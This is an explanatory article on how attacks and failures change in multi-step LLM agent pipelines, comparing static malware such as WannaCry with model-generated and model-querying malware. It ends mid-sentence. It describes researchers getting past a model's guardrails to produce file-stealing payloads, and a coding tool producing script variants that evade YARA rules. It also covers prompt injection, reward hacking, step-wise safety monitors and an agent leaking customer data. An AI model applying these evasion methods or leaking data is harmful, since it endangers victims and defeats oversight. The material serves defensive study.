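# How Attacks and Failures Change in Multi-Step LLM Agent Pipelines

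## Agents, feedback loops and static malware

A large language model (LLM) is a program that receives text and produces a continuation of it. A chatbot does this once per question. In an LLM agent, the model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result as more text before choosing again. Companies use agents to write code, search databases and answer email. Attackers can also use agents or attack those of others, and an agent can do damage without an attacker.

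The steps matter for security because each result can change the agent's next action. A failed attempt produces an error message, which often contains a clue about what to try instead. Conventional malware makes little use of such clues because its author decides before release how it will respond to each case. The difference is one of degree, since older malware could also react, within limits, to what it found.

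### One loop, step by step

Suppose someone gives an agent a file of a shop's orders and asks for total sales by month. The model writes a short script and runs it. The script crashes, and the error message shows that the file has no column named "date". The model reads the first lines of the file and finds that the column is named "order date". It rewrites the script, runs it again and gets a table of twelve totals.

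An agent is a language model that chooses which actions to take with tools, receives the results and continues until the task ends. The tools here run code and open files. The model itself only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, finds any request to run a script in that text, runs the script and returns the output. The harness also supplies the standing instructions, keeps any notes between steps and sets limits, such as the number of attempts or which folders the agent can access. Feedback is whatever the system returns after an action, such as an error message, a test result, a score or another agent's reply.

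The full sequence of actions and observations in one run is the trajectory. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, write it as

τ = (a1, o1, a2, o2, ..., aT, oT),

where each a is an action, each o is the observation that follows it, and T is the number of steps. In the shop example a1 is the first script, o1 the error message, a2 the request to see the file, o2 its first lines, a3 the second script and o3 the table, so T is 3. The runs in their own experiments had between 2 and 25 steps, with a mean of 8.3. What makes the sequence a loop is that a2 depends on o1. Had the first script worked, the model would never have opened the file to look at its headings.

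Developers often join several model calls or agents into a pipeline, where the output of one becomes the input of the next. For example, one model may write code while another writes the tests that the code has to pass.

In the harmless case, the loop ended because the script ran without an error, but the script could still have been wrong, for example by counting refunds as sales. Feedback catches only the errors that somebody thought to check for. A model can also raise its score on a check in ways nobody intended, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

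### Output, memory and weights

The agent's output changed between the first script and the second. Its context, the text that the model receives at a given step, also changed, because by then it included the error message and the first lines of the file. The model's weights, the numerical parameters that training sets, did not change, so the same model given the same request next week is as likely as before to make the same mistake unless it receives a note about the column's name. If the harness saves such a note and inserts it into next week's instructions, the change outlasts the run as stored memory.

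Most research on attacks and failures in agent pipelines concerns changes to a model's output or context. Repeatedly revising an output in response to feedback, without changing the model's weights, is usually called iterative refinement. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that involves both kinds of change and measures how much malicious code varies when a commercial model writes it repeatedly. An ordinary Python program passed the errors from each test back to the model, which revised its code. In one of the two settings, the program also kept a file describing earlier successful versions and inserted it into later prompts, with an instruction to do something different. After too many failures, it wiped the session and started over. Anyone with access to the machine could open, copy or delete the file of earlier versions.

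In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between the knowledge a model has from training, the context it gets from its surroundings, and its ability to reason and decide. Their harness has a memory, a set of tools and a core that processes observations. They argue that a small model may correctly work out that a server has a certain weakness and still fail because it lacks some technical detail, which a harness can supply at the right moment. They hypothesize that this is why earlier evaluations found small models fairly harmless. If they are right, testing a model without a harness can understate what the same model does inside a good one.

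### WannaCry

The baseline for comparison is static malware, malicious software whose author fixes the attack logic before release, even if the software's appearance varies. A well-documented example is WannaCry, a worm that carried ransomware. A worm is a self-contained program that copies itself from machine to machine without help from a user, and ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the outbreak of 12 May 2017 affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It affected at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, although the health service was not its specific target.

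Microsoft (2017) reported during the outbreak that WannaCry spread through one flaw in Windows file-sharing software, using attack code that was already public. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, about two months before the outbreak. The attack code worked only against unpatched machines running Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 or older systems. The worm found victims by scanning the local network and generating random internet addresses, skipping unusable ranges. When the attack code failed, as it did on Windows 10, WannaCry had no way to look for another weakness.

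The program did make some decisions. *WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie's study for the security firm Sophos, explains that the worm checked whether a new target was already infected and skipped it if so. Before doing anything else on a machine, it also tried to contact a certain web domain, and it went ahead with the attack only if the connection failed. Nobody owned the domain until two British researchers registered it on the day of the outbreak. The code had no instruction for this case, so from then on the worm shut itself down wherever the connection went through.

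Later variants of WannaCry got around this "kill switch". Between October and December 2018 Sophos logged 5,140,172 detections, among which Mackenzie counted 12,481 distinct files. The original file turned up only 40 times. He obtained 2,725 of the variants, which accounted for 97.8% of the detections, and found that somebody had disabled the kill switch in every one. The edits looked like direct changes to the bytes of the finished program, which suggests that people other than WannaCry's creators made them. All 2,725 also carried a damaged archive, and none of those he ran encrypted any files. People created a feedback loop of a sort when they saw the worm stop, altered a copy and released it, but no running instance of WannaCry altered its own plan.

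### Signatures, disguises and behaviour

Scanners recognise known malware mainly by signatures. *Evolution and Detection of Polymorphic and Metamorphic Malwares* (2014) defines a signature as a sequence of bytes from a known malicious program, long enough to distinguish it from any harmless one. If the scanner requires an exact match, malware that differs even slightly from the signature escapes detection. *The State-of-the-Art in AI-Based Malware Detection Techniques* (2022) uses the term more broadly for any listed indicator of an attack, including a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), a malicious domain or a pattern of network traffic. Signature matching is fast and raises few false alarms, but someone must first catch and analyse a sample of the malware.

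The original WannaCry was easy to detect by its file hash, because the worm delivered the same file to every machine. The variants had thousands of different hashes, but a single Sophos detection covered all 12,481 of them by spotting the WannaCry payload as it arrived in the Windows directory. How easily a signature breaks therefore depends a good deal on which feature the defender chooses to match.

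Malware authors disguised their programs long before language models existed. The 1260 virus, written in 1990, varied its decryption routine from copy to copy. A 2005 guide from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes polymorphic code from metamorphic code. Polymorphic code encrypts its body and changes both the encryption and the decryption routine, so each copy looks different while the underlying code stays the same. Metamorphic code rewrites the body itself, for example by adding useless instructions or reordering its parts. Both techniques leave the program's behavior unchanged. Hortea and colleagues use "polymorphism" more loosely, for any set of differing programs that a model writes from one specification, and they acknowledge that some of these may be closer to metamorphic code.

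Defenders found partial answers to both encrypted and metamorphic malware. *Malware Detection Using Dynamic Birthmarks* (2019) describes code emulation, in which the scanner runs a suspect file on a simulated computer until the file has decrypted itself, then applies an ordinary signature. The 2022 review's claim that signatures cannot detect encrypted malware is therefore true only for scanners that examine just the stored file. Metamorphic code has no fixed body for emulation to reveal, and NIST judged it considerably harder to handle, although signatures with wildcards, which allow any value for some bytes, caught certain specimens.

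Behavioural detection recognises malicious software by what it does when it runs. The detector usually runs the suspect file in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, records its actions and has a classifier judge them. Disguising the code helps less here, since ransomware still has to encrypt files at some point. But a program can try to recognise the sandbox. Mackenzie thinks this is the likelier purpose of WannaCry's kill switch, the domain check that stopped the outbreak. Some sandboxes fake an answer to every web request, so an answer from a domain that nobody owned would have shown that the program was under observation.

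Large-scale variety in malware also predates LLM agents. In *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, Souppaya and Scarfone (2013) described toolkits that let unskilled attackers produce customised malware. They concluded that largely signature-based controls could not keep up with attackers who sent every victim something unique, and recommended using several different detection techniques together.

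### How much "static" rules out

"Static" therefore means that the author wrote the program's range of decisions in advance. The program can still change its appearance or behave differently in different places. Many viruses have a trigger, a condition that sets off the harmful part. Nimda, another example in the NIST guide, could spread through email attachments, unprotected shared folders, web servers with known flaws, and the browsers of people who visited an infected server. Which of these worked depended on the systems it reached. An analyst with enough time could read the code of Nimda or WannaCry and list every kind of response it contains.

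Guan and colleagues call this encoded logic. They contrast it with generated logic, in which a model composes an attack during the run from what it has observed of the target. They built an AI-driven worm that works this way to test the idea. Encoded logic tends to fail when the target differs from what the author assumed. With generated logic, the model can use the result of a failed attempt to plan the next one, and if a patch closes one route, it can look for others.

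LLM agents are also partly static. A model's weights are as fixed during a run as WannaCry's bytes, and the harness has fixed prompts, tools and limits, any of which may leave traces that a defender can look for. The difference is that the attacker no longer writes out each response.

Static malware can also do great harm without adapting. Guan and colleagues point out that patching the finite set of flaws that a traditional worm exploits has been enough to interrupt its spread, though this holds only for machines that get the patch. Mackenzie recorded more than 4.3 million blocked WannaCry attacks in August 2019, over two years after the patch came out, and notes that a computer infected before its owner patched it would go on attacking others.

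### Where the attacker stands

In the threat model of Hortea and colleagues, the attacker runs the whole feedback loop on a private machine, generating malicious code, testing it and using the results to repair it. The defender sees nothing until the finished program arrives. If an attacker instead points an agent at a live target, the feedback comes from the target's replies, which the defender can observe and perhaps control.

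Other attackers target someone else's loop. Their main technique is prompt injection, in which the attacker places text in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a document, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. This works because the model receives both the user's request and the material as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from data. In the notation above, the attacker writes part of some observation o, and every later action may change as a result. The attacker needs no access to the model or the harness. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work on self-replicating prompts that target AI email assistants, so that one poisoned message leads to more.

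A loop can also go wrong without an attacker. Dhodapkar and Pishori give the example of an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. It searches the customer records, reads emails that contain personal details, saves the material to a working file and sends the summary with the raw customer data still in it. Every action would pass a safety check based on its immediate context, but the trajectory as a whole is a data leak. An investigator who saw only the final email could not tell this case from a prompt injection, and would need to check the agent's earlier observations for injected text.

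One study tested how much is missed when each step is checked on its own, using 357 runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated workplace tasks, with 72 runs held back for testing. A second model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and raised a false alarm on 38.2% of the safe runs. A monitor that tracked the most sensitive data and the most powerful tool the agent had used so far caught 94.7%, with false alarms on 11.8%. The comparison probably overstates the monitor's advantage, because much the same rules about tools and files produced both its inputs and the labels it had to predict. Those rules also ignored the content of emails, so an agent that had carefully removed personal details from its summary could still have been labelled a violator. All 100 runs on research and communication tasks were labelled as violations.

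## Code rewritten by a model before release

When an attacker runs the whole feedback loop before release, the finished file is static malware. It contains no model and cannot revise itself, unlike PROMPTFLUX, a malware family that queries a model while it runs. Defenders need to know which features change from one version of the file to the next and which stay the same.

### Generator, tester, error report, stopping rule

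The generator is a model that writes the code. The tester runs the code and checks the results. The generator receives a report of any errors, and a stopping rule determines when to accept the code or give up.

In the experiment by Hortea and colleagues, Anthropic's commercial model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the code and, in separate sessions, most of the tests. The researchers worked around the model's safety guardrails. They asked for a program that steals files, in four stages: one module finds files of certain types, another encrypts them, a third sends them to a server, and a final script joins the modules. They ran everything in isolation, with dummy files and a stand-in server on the same machine. The study did not cover how the program would reach a victim's computer.

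Because the model that wrote the tests could write faulty ones, the Python program that ran the loop sent errors from crashed test scripts back to it for repair. If the test ran properly but the module failed a check, the generator received the details. A module advanced only after passing every check. The file-finding module, for instance, had to find the target files and leave out the decoys. For the final stage, ordinary code replaced the model as tester. It ran the whole payload, decrypted what had arrived at the server and compared it byte for byte with the original files.

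Most payloads needed no repair. A run with no retries takes seven model calls, four to write code and three to write tests. Of the 100 payloads that the model wrote from functional instructions alone, 79 needed only those seven calls. When the instructions also told it to differ from earlier versions, 63 needed only seven. The encryption module most often needed extra calls, for 10 payloads in the first setting and 20 in the second. With a model this capable, most of the variety came from repeating the request rather than from repairing errors.

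### Measuring the distance between two programs

To compare programs by structure, the researchers turned each one into a syntax tree, which shows how its parts nest. The tree for print(2 + 3) has "print" at the top, "+" below it, and 2 and 3 below that, so it has four nodes. The tree edit distance (TED) between two trees is the smallest number of single-node changes that turns one into the other, where a change inserts, deletes or relabels a node. Dividing by the size of the larger tree makes long and short programs comparable:

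d(A, B) = TED(A, B) / max(|A|, |B|),

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of nodes in the two trees.

The tree for print(2 + 3 × 4) has six nodes. Inserting "×" and 4 turns the tree for print(2 + 3) into this one, so the distance is 2/6, or about 0.33. The tree for print(5) has only two nodes. Turning the tree for print(2 + 3) into it takes two deletions and a relabelling, so the distance is 3/4, or 0.75, although both programs print the same number. A large distance means that two programs have different structures, but they may still do exactly the same thing.

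The study also measured the "semantic distance" between programs. UniXcoder, a model trained on code, converts each program into a list of numbers, and the distance between two programs depends on the angle between their lists. UniXcoder never runs the programs, so this distance doesn't directly measure differences in what they do.

### Two hundred payloads

The researchers compared every pair of payloads within each group of 100, which makes 4,950 pairs per group. The means were as follows.

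| Stage | Structural distance, functional instructions only | Structural distance, instruction to differ | Semantic distance, functional instructions only | Semantic distance, instruction to differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.347 | 0.376 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Encryption | 0.379 | 0.432 | 0.120 | 0.108 |
| Sending | 0.241 | 0.257 | 0.171 | 0.099 |
| Integration | 0.085 | 0.384 | 0.025 | 0.144 |

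The model's code varied considerably even when the instructions didn't ask for variety. Of the 100 encryption modules it wrote from functional instructions, 89 used the same broad family of cipher, but their structures differed widely. When the instructions asked for novelty, every module had a different design, and even the two most similar were 0.26 apart. Some sensible precautions also disappeared. With functional instructions, 23 of the file-finding modules limited their search depth without being asked to, but none did when the instructions asked for novelty.

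Integration changed most. With functional instructions alone, all 100 scripts followed one template and were 53 to 67 lines long. With the instruction to differ, they were 93 to 246 lines long, and the mean structural distance rose from 0.085 to 0.384. Much of the new code held the data in unusual ways or processed the files in unusual orders, which the task did not require. The higher distance therefore shows that the model can vary simple connecting code on demand, but it is weaker evidence that the model found different ways to solve the problem.

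Hortea and colleagues conclude that the instruction to differ fragments the structure of the code, so tools that group malware into families can no longer track it. They tested this with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that leaves a program unassigned if too few others resemble it. The conclusion clearly holds for integration, where the unassigned share rose from zero to 90%. The share barely changed for the file-finding modules, from 91% to 93%. At the sending stage it fell from 81% to 2%, because nearly all the modules now fell into two groups according to the network protocol they used.

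The clusters based on UniXcoder are harder to interpret. Under the instruction to differ, all 100 modules formed a single cluster at each of the first three stages. Hortea and colleagues see this as a problem for defenders because their models can no longer tell the variants apart. But a single cluster might help a defender who wants to recognise the variants as one family, provided that harmless scripts fall outside it, which the study does not report testing.

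### What a payload cost

The reported cost per validated payload was $0.41 with functional instructions alone and $0.73 with the added instruction to differ from earlier versions. Both figures assume a discount for repeated prompt text, and at list prices they would be $0.44 and $1.16. The second setting cost more mainly because each prompt included descriptions of earlier versions, which raised the average prompt length from 8,100 to 40,600 tokens (the word fragments used to bill for a model's use).

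The true cost is probably somewhat higher, because the reported figures appear to leave out the tester's 326 and 344 calls. The calls in the cost breakdown add up to exactly 419 and 447, which are the numbers of calls to the generator. The figures also exclude the work of building the pipeline. Even if testing doubled the cost, an attacker could afford a separate version for each victim.

Small models did much worse. Hortea and colleagues tested seven that can run on an ordinary computer (20 million to 1.5 billion parameters) on the file-finding stage alone. The five smallest produced no working modules. The best, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, produced 126 in 2,480 attempts (5.1%). Its modules had a mean structural distance of 0.452, higher than those from Claude Opus at the same stage. The researchers attribute this to stray text, calls to functions that do not exist and unfinished blocks of code,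 which is odd because the modules were reported to have passed the tests. Either way, structural distance alone is a poor measure of how well a model disguises code, because broken code also scores high.

They conclude that small models are not viable for this purpose. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because one success in about 20 attempts may be tolerable when attempts are nearly free. Nobody tested the small models on the harder stages.

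### One signature for every payload

Despite this variety, a single static signature matched every finished payload in both groups. The researchers split each program into tokens (the smallest units of the programming language, such as names and symbols) and searched for runs of one to ten consecutive tokens that many programs shared, excluding runs made up only of the language's own vocabulary. At the sending and integration stages, one run was enough to cover all 100 samples, whatever run length they used. The file-finding and encryption modules, taken separately, sometimes needed two or three runs.

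The shared runs came from the interfaces between modules, because the final script has to load each module by file name and call its functions by name, and those names never changed. Hortea and colleagues describe the polymorphism as "wide but shallow" and argue that one captured sample can still yield a rule for the whole family.

This result has several limitations. The pipeline's instructions specified how the modules had to fit together, so Claude did not choose to leave the names unchanged. The study acknowledges that an attacker who asked for one undivided program would remove the module boundaries. The researchers picked the signature after examining all 100 samples in a group, then counted how many of the same samples it matched. They did not test it on new payloads or harmless programs. They also did not test behavioural detection, which their threat model excludes.

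### A detection rule inside the loop

Roedig, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware*, got nearly the opposite result. The four researchers, at University College Cork, asked the AI coding tool Cursor for a short script that copies a folder of test data and sends it to a server on the same machine. They then asked Cursor for a rule to catch the script using YARA, a widely used tool that searches files for patterns.

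Next they asked Cursor for a version of the script that had the same function but that the rule would not match. Cursor could run the detector itself to check whether a version got through. When one did, Cursor updated the rules to catch it and the cycle began again. This produced six variants of the original script, each of which evaded the rules that existed when Cursor wrote it and was caught by a rule added afterwards. The variants disguised their text in different ways and used different standard programs to send the data.

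Static signatures succeeded in one study and failed in the other largely because of when the defender wrote them. Hortea and colleagues derived their signature after the model had finished rewriting the code, so the model never saw it. In the Cork study, the rule was written first and was part of the tester, so Cursor could check directly whether each disguise worked. Attackers can often do the same, because security communities share many of their detection rules.

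The Cork rules were also easy to evade. Roedig and colleagues point out that Cursor wrote them narrowly, and that a human analyst would probably have tried to make them more general. Seven scripts from one tool show that evasion is possible, but they cannot show how often it would succeed against rules that a professional wrote.

The researchers then ran all seven scripts and monitored them with two tools. The first, strace, logged each script's requests to the operating system. Every log showed access to the secret folder, a program packing the files into an archive, and a network connection to the server. The second tool, Falco, raised one warning when a program read from the folder and another when a program connected to the server. It raised both warnings for every variant and identified the program responsible.

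This supports the claim that behaviour is harder to disguise than code, but the two kinds of detection were tested differently. Nobody asked Cursor to evade strace or Falco. The Falco rules named the exact folder and server, which a defender would not normally know in advance, and a legitimate backup program might trigger both. Falco also checks each event separately, so it cannot by itself detect that a program read the folder and then connected to the server. Roedig and colleagues plan to study malware that reorders its steps, spreads them across several programs or waits between them.

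### Antivirus engines and trained classifiers

Researchers had used models to disguise existing malware before these studies. Hortea and colleagues cite a December 2024 experiment by Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showing that obfuscation by a model could help malicious JavaScript evade detection. That work and much of what soon followed used an earlier generation of models.

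*LLMalMorph* (Akil, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter model, to rewrite the source code of ten real Windows malware samples one function at a time, producing 618 variants. When a variant did not compile, a researcher fixed the syntax or build settings by hand but left the program's logic alone. In the later experiments, the model made such repairs itself.

VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines, scanned the variants. For the simplest sample, the average share of engines that flagged the file fell from 72.0% to 40.7%. The share fell by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points for several other samples and barely changed for an information stealer called Predator. On another scanning service, Hybrid Analysis, deliberate obfuscation raised detection of the simplest sample from about 27% to 41%, perhaps because the model had inserted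 a well-known trick for hindering analysts.

A variant that evades detection is useful to an attacker only if it still works. Akil and colleagues tested whether variants still worked by recording the sequence of system functions that each program called. They found the longest series of calls that appeared in the same order in the original and the variant, then divided its length by the number of calls in the original. If the original calls A, B, C and D, a variant that calls A, X, B, C and D scores 4/4, because extra calls don't lower the score, while one that calls A, C, B and D scores 3/4. The threshold for passing was 0.96. For four of the samples, more than 66% of the variants that were harder to detect passed. The variants that failed may have become harder to detect partly because they no longer did the same job as the original.

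*MalGEN* (Saha and Shukla, 2025) built new programs instead of rewriting old ones. Saha and Shukla wrote 120 descriptions of malicious behaviour and gave each to eight small coding models, for both Windows and Linux, for a total of 1,920 attempts. One agent split the task into parts, another wrote code for each part, and a third combined the pieces. The pipeline produced an executable file in 977 attempts (50.9%), compared with 30.3% when a single model wrote everything at once.

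One of the eight models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, succeeded in 52% of its attempts, while Hortea and colleagues report 5.1% for a slightly larger model. The gap comes mainly from different definitions of success. MalGEN counted a file if the pipeline could build it into an executable, with only basic checks such as one for valid syntax. Hortea and colleagues required a module to pass a set of tests of its behavior. The programming languages and tasks also differed. Because the same model scores much lower under a stricter test, neither figure measures the abilities of small models in general.

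On average, 45.71% of the MalGEN files were not flagged by any VirusTotal engine. Saha and Shukla also tested behavioural detection, which makes their study a useful check on the Cork result. They trained seven standard classifiers on system-call records from known malware and harmless programs. The classifiers were 85% to 94% accurate on programs from the same collections, but only 65% to 78% on the MalGEN files.

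The Cork variants all carried out one known theft, and the researchers wrote rules for that specific theft. The MalGEN programs carried out many different tasks, using combinations of actions that rarely appeared in the classifiers' training data. Behavioural detection still caught most of them, but it worked less well than on the Cork variants because the behaviour was new. Human-written malware with unfamiliar behaviour would be harder to detect for the same reason.

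### A one-off script in a real intrusion

Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes an intrusion that the security company investigated. On 3 June 2026, an intruder used stolen credentials to log in to a Windows server inside an organisation's network. Within minutes, they ran a script that listed the network's users, computers and groups. About half an hour later, they brought in a legitimate file-transfer tool that thieves often use to copy data out, then a known program for finding shared folders.

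Huntress thinks a language model wrote the script. Its title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the intruder pasted error messages into a chatbot until the code ran. If so, the intruder did by hand what the Python program did in Hortea and colleagues' experiment. The script also tried five ways of finding the network's main directory server, where a human programmer would probably have chosen one or two, and it produced a polished web page summarising the stolen information. One fallback still contained an example server name that the model had apparently supplied. All this evidence is circumstantial, although the leftover name is fairly strong evidence that somebody copied the code without reading it closely.

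That leftover also shows the limits of the loop. The last of the five methods could not have worked on the victim's network, but no error message had prompted the intruder to fix it, perhaps because an earlier method always succeeded when the intruder tested the script. The five methods were fixed in advance, so the script could not generate a sixth.

Huntress argues that signatures based on file hashes are a poor defence against such scripts, because nobody had seen this one before and it is unlikely to reappear in the same form. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* goes further and calls hashes and signatures useless against it. But Huntress reports no antivirus test of the script, and a broader signature might have matched part of it. The investigators recovered the full text from a Windows log that stores scripts as they run. The rest of the attack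 followed a familiar pattern, and Huntress writes that AI was not "changing the game".

*Exposed Server Reveals AI-Assisted Phishing Toolkit Behind WebDAV Malware Campaign* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 recovered 1,048 files from a malware operator's unprotected server, including test notes and failed experiments. The operator had been trying to reproduce a published attack on a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched in June 2025. The original method no longer worked on a newer version of Windows, so the operator prepared 59 test files aimed at other programs, with a theory for each and an order in which to try them. Rapid7 infers that a language model helped, based on the style of the notes and a reference to an open-source coding tool. Here too, the revision took place before release, although the server also held logs from a live campaign.

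### What the tests held constant

In these cases the model varied the algorithms, the code layout, the order of operations and the choice of helper programs. The connections between modules in the experiment of Hortea and colleagues and the basic actions of the Cork scripts stayed constant because of how the researchers set up the loop. A payload that used the wrong names would not have run, and one that did not deliver the files would have failed the test.

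Unsurprisingly, then, behaviour changed less than code. LLMalMorph applied the strictest test, counting a variant as functional only if it made nearly the same system calls in the same order. The other tests mostly checked the result, which leaves a model more freedom to change how the code achieves it. Roedig and colleagues note, for example, that an attacker could pack files without the operating system's usual archiving program, although small devices offer few alternatives.

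When the test includes a detector, the model has to change the features that detector looks for. This happened with the YARA rules in the Cork study. Hortea and colleagues warn that attackers could do the same with the code-reading models that defenders use to compare programs. None of these studies included a behavioural monitor in the test. A program that steals files must still read them and send them somewhere, but so must a backup program. Neither Hortea and colleagues nor the Cork group measured how often their detectors would confuse the two.

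## Malware that queries a model while it runs

An attacker can also leave part of a program for a model to write while the program runs on the victim's computer. The file contains a prompt, the internet address of a model provider and usually an API key, a secret string the provider uses to identify which customer to bill. The program sends the prompt to the provider and uses the model's reply as code, a command or a decision.

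Getting instructions from a model at run time helps the attacker because a scanner can't find them in the stored file, and because they may differ from one machine to the next even when the prompt is the same. The malware has a feedback loop only if it puts the result of one action into a later prompt, so that a2 depends on o1 in the earlier notation. If it sends the same prompt every time, the replies may still vary, but not in response to what worked before.

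Descriptions of such malware often omit this distinction. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), for example, presents the PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL families as a significant step toward "more autonomous and adaptive malware". The table lists six families, roughly in order of how much they leave to the model.

| Malware | What it sends | What comes back | Result returned to the model? | Status |
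|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | A request to disguise or rewrite its code | New code | None described | In development |
| HONESTCUE | A fixed request for a short program | Source code | None described | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | Fixed requests for Windows commands | Commands | None described | In use against Ukraine |
| PromptLock | Requests for scripts | Scripts | None described by Google | Proof of concept |
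| PromptSpy | A description of the phone's screen | Taps and swipes | Yes, the next screen | No confirmed infections |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Three facts about the computer and a menu | One choice from the menu | None described | No confirmed use |

### Code on request

Google's analysts found PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. It is a dropper, a program that puts other software on a computer, and it runs a decoy installer to hide its activity. One version has a module called "Thinking Robot", which periodically queries Google's model Gemini for code that antivirus software would miss. Another version prompts Gemini every hour to rewrite the program's entire source code, and is designed to save the result in the folder of programs that Windows starts automatically.

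Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that the malware was still in development or testing. In the "Thinking Robot" version, the author had switched off the function that would update the program, although the program still logged Gemini's answers. The malware also limited its calls to Gemini and could not break into a device or network. Google disabled the accounts involved.

The larger gap is that Google describes no step in which PROMPTFLUX checks whether a new version runs or gets past a scanner. The laboratory pipelines in the previous section had a tester for this purpose, and even a much newer model sometimes needed its error reports. Without a tester, errors can accumulate from one version to the next. If each rewrite works with probability p, independently of the others, and every new version replaces the last, the chance of still having a working program after n rewrites is

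pⁿ.

If p = 0.95, the chance that every hourly rewrite in a day succeeds is 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29. Nobody has measured p for PROMPTFLUX, so this only illustrates how quickly a small error rate would compound.

Every version of the hourly rewriter also had to contain the same decoy, the same API key and the instructions for the next rewrite. Unless the rewriting disguised them too, those fixed parts could give a defender something to match, as the unchanging module names did in Hortea and colleagues' experiment.

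HONESTCUE, malware that Google first saw in September 2025, uses a model to write the code for one of its stages. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), it sends Gemini a fixed request for a short program that downloads and runs another file. It then compiles the reply and runs it in memory, which leaves no copy of that stage on the disk. The request describes an ordinary programming task, and Google thinks it unlikely that anyone who saw only the request would call it malicious. A model that refuses harmful requests therefore offers little protection against this malware.

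A single account uploaded many slightly different HONESTCUE samples to VirusTotal, perhaps to see which ones the antivirus engines caught. Google infers that one developer or a small group was testing the idea. If both are right, a person was using the scan results to revise the program by hand, much as other malware authors do.

### Commands on request

PROMPTSTEAL is the best-documented case from a real operation. Google attributes it to APT28, which works for the Russian government, and says this was the first time its analysts had seen malware query a language model in a live attack. According to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, calls the same malware LAMEHUG and linked it to a phishing campaign in July 2025.

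PROMPTSTEAL poses as an image generator. While the victim answers its questions about pictures, it sends requests in the background to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model on the Hugging Face platform. One request is for Windows commands that collect information about the computer and its network, and another is for commands that copy documents from the user's folders. PROMPTSTEAL runs the returned commands without checking them, then sends the collected material to the attackers' server.

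In this sequence the results go to the attackers, not the model, so if a command fails, the model doesn't receive the error message and can't suggest a different command. The attackers had already decided what to steal and which folder to gather it in, and the prompts named that folder. PROMPTSTEAL's plan is as static as WannaCry's, though the wording of its commands can vary. That variation hinders scanners, but a monitor that watches for a program copying a user's documents into one folder and sending them out would record much the same activity each time.

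PROMPTSTEAL's developers changed its design. Google Threat Intelligence Group found later samples with added disguises and a different way of contacting the attackers' server.

PromptLock is ransomware that uses a model to write scripts while it runs. The scripts survey a computer's files, copy them off the machine and encrypt them, on either Windows or Linux. Google lists PromptLock as a proof of concept and doesn't describe it sending results back to the model.

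QUIETVAULT, another malware family that Google saw in operations, is harder to classify. It steals developers' login tokens, then prompts AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's computer to search it for other secrets, so it would not need its own API key. Many such tools are full agents, so QUIETVAULT may also get a complete feedback loop without containing one, but Google doesn't describe the searches in enough detail to show whether this happened.

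### Finding the way across a screen

PromptSpy, which the security company ESET described in February 2026, does have a feedback loop. It runs on Android phones and mainly lets an attacker view and control the device remotely. It uses Gemini only to pin its own app in the list of recent apps, so that neither the user nor the system can easily close it.

The way to pin an app differs between phone makers and Android versions, so a fixed script would fail on many devices. PromptSpy instead sends Gemini a text description of the screen, with the label and position of each element. Gemini returns an instruction to tap or swipe. PromptSpy carries it out through Android's accessibility features, which exist to help people with disabilities use a phone, and then sends Gemini a description of the new screen. This repeats until Gemini's reply confirms that the app is pinned.

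In PromptSpy, the second action (a2) does depend on the first observation (o1). If the first tap opens the wrong menu, Gemini receives that menu and can choose a way out of it, even though the malware's author never wrote instructions for that phone. But the author chose the loop's single goal in advance, and conventional code does the spying. ESET had seen no infections in its own monitoring data and thought PromptSpy might be a proof of concept. However, a website apparently meant for distributing it suggested that somebody had planned to use it.

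### Four models and a menu

Malware that stays on a computer usually gets its instructions from the attacker through a command-and-control server. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a Windows program that gives this role to commercial language models. The program targets passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Fetterman is a researcher at Talos, Cisco's threat research group, which calls the program CLOSEDQUORUM.

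The Russian magazine Хакер's *Малварь ClosedQuorum использует Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen и Mistral для принятия решений* (2026) reports that after infecting a computer, ClosedQuorum sends the models the computer's name, its Windows version and whether the malware has administrator rights. The models then choose from four actions. "Steal" takes login credentials from memory, saved browser passwords and wallet data, all at once. "Inject" generates malicious code and hides it inside another process. "Persist" keeps the malware on the computer. "Move" is meant for spreading to other machines, but the sample contains no code to do this.

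CLOSEDQUORUM queries up to four models one after another: DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini. SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* explains that each model has to answer in a fixed data format so that the program can count its choice as a vote. The action with the most votes wins. In a tie, the program uses DeepSeek's choice, or Qwen's if DeepSeek gave no usable answer, then Mistral's, then Gemini's.

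Suppose DeepSeek and Gemini choose "steal" while Qwen and Mistral choose "persist". The vote is tied at two each, so the program steals. If Gemini had chosen "inject" instead, "persist" would have won with two votes against one for each of the others. When all four models answer, DeepSeek's choice wins whenever at least one other model agrees with it, because the remaining two can then do no better than tie. If the models picked at random among the three working actions, this would happen with probability

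1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27,

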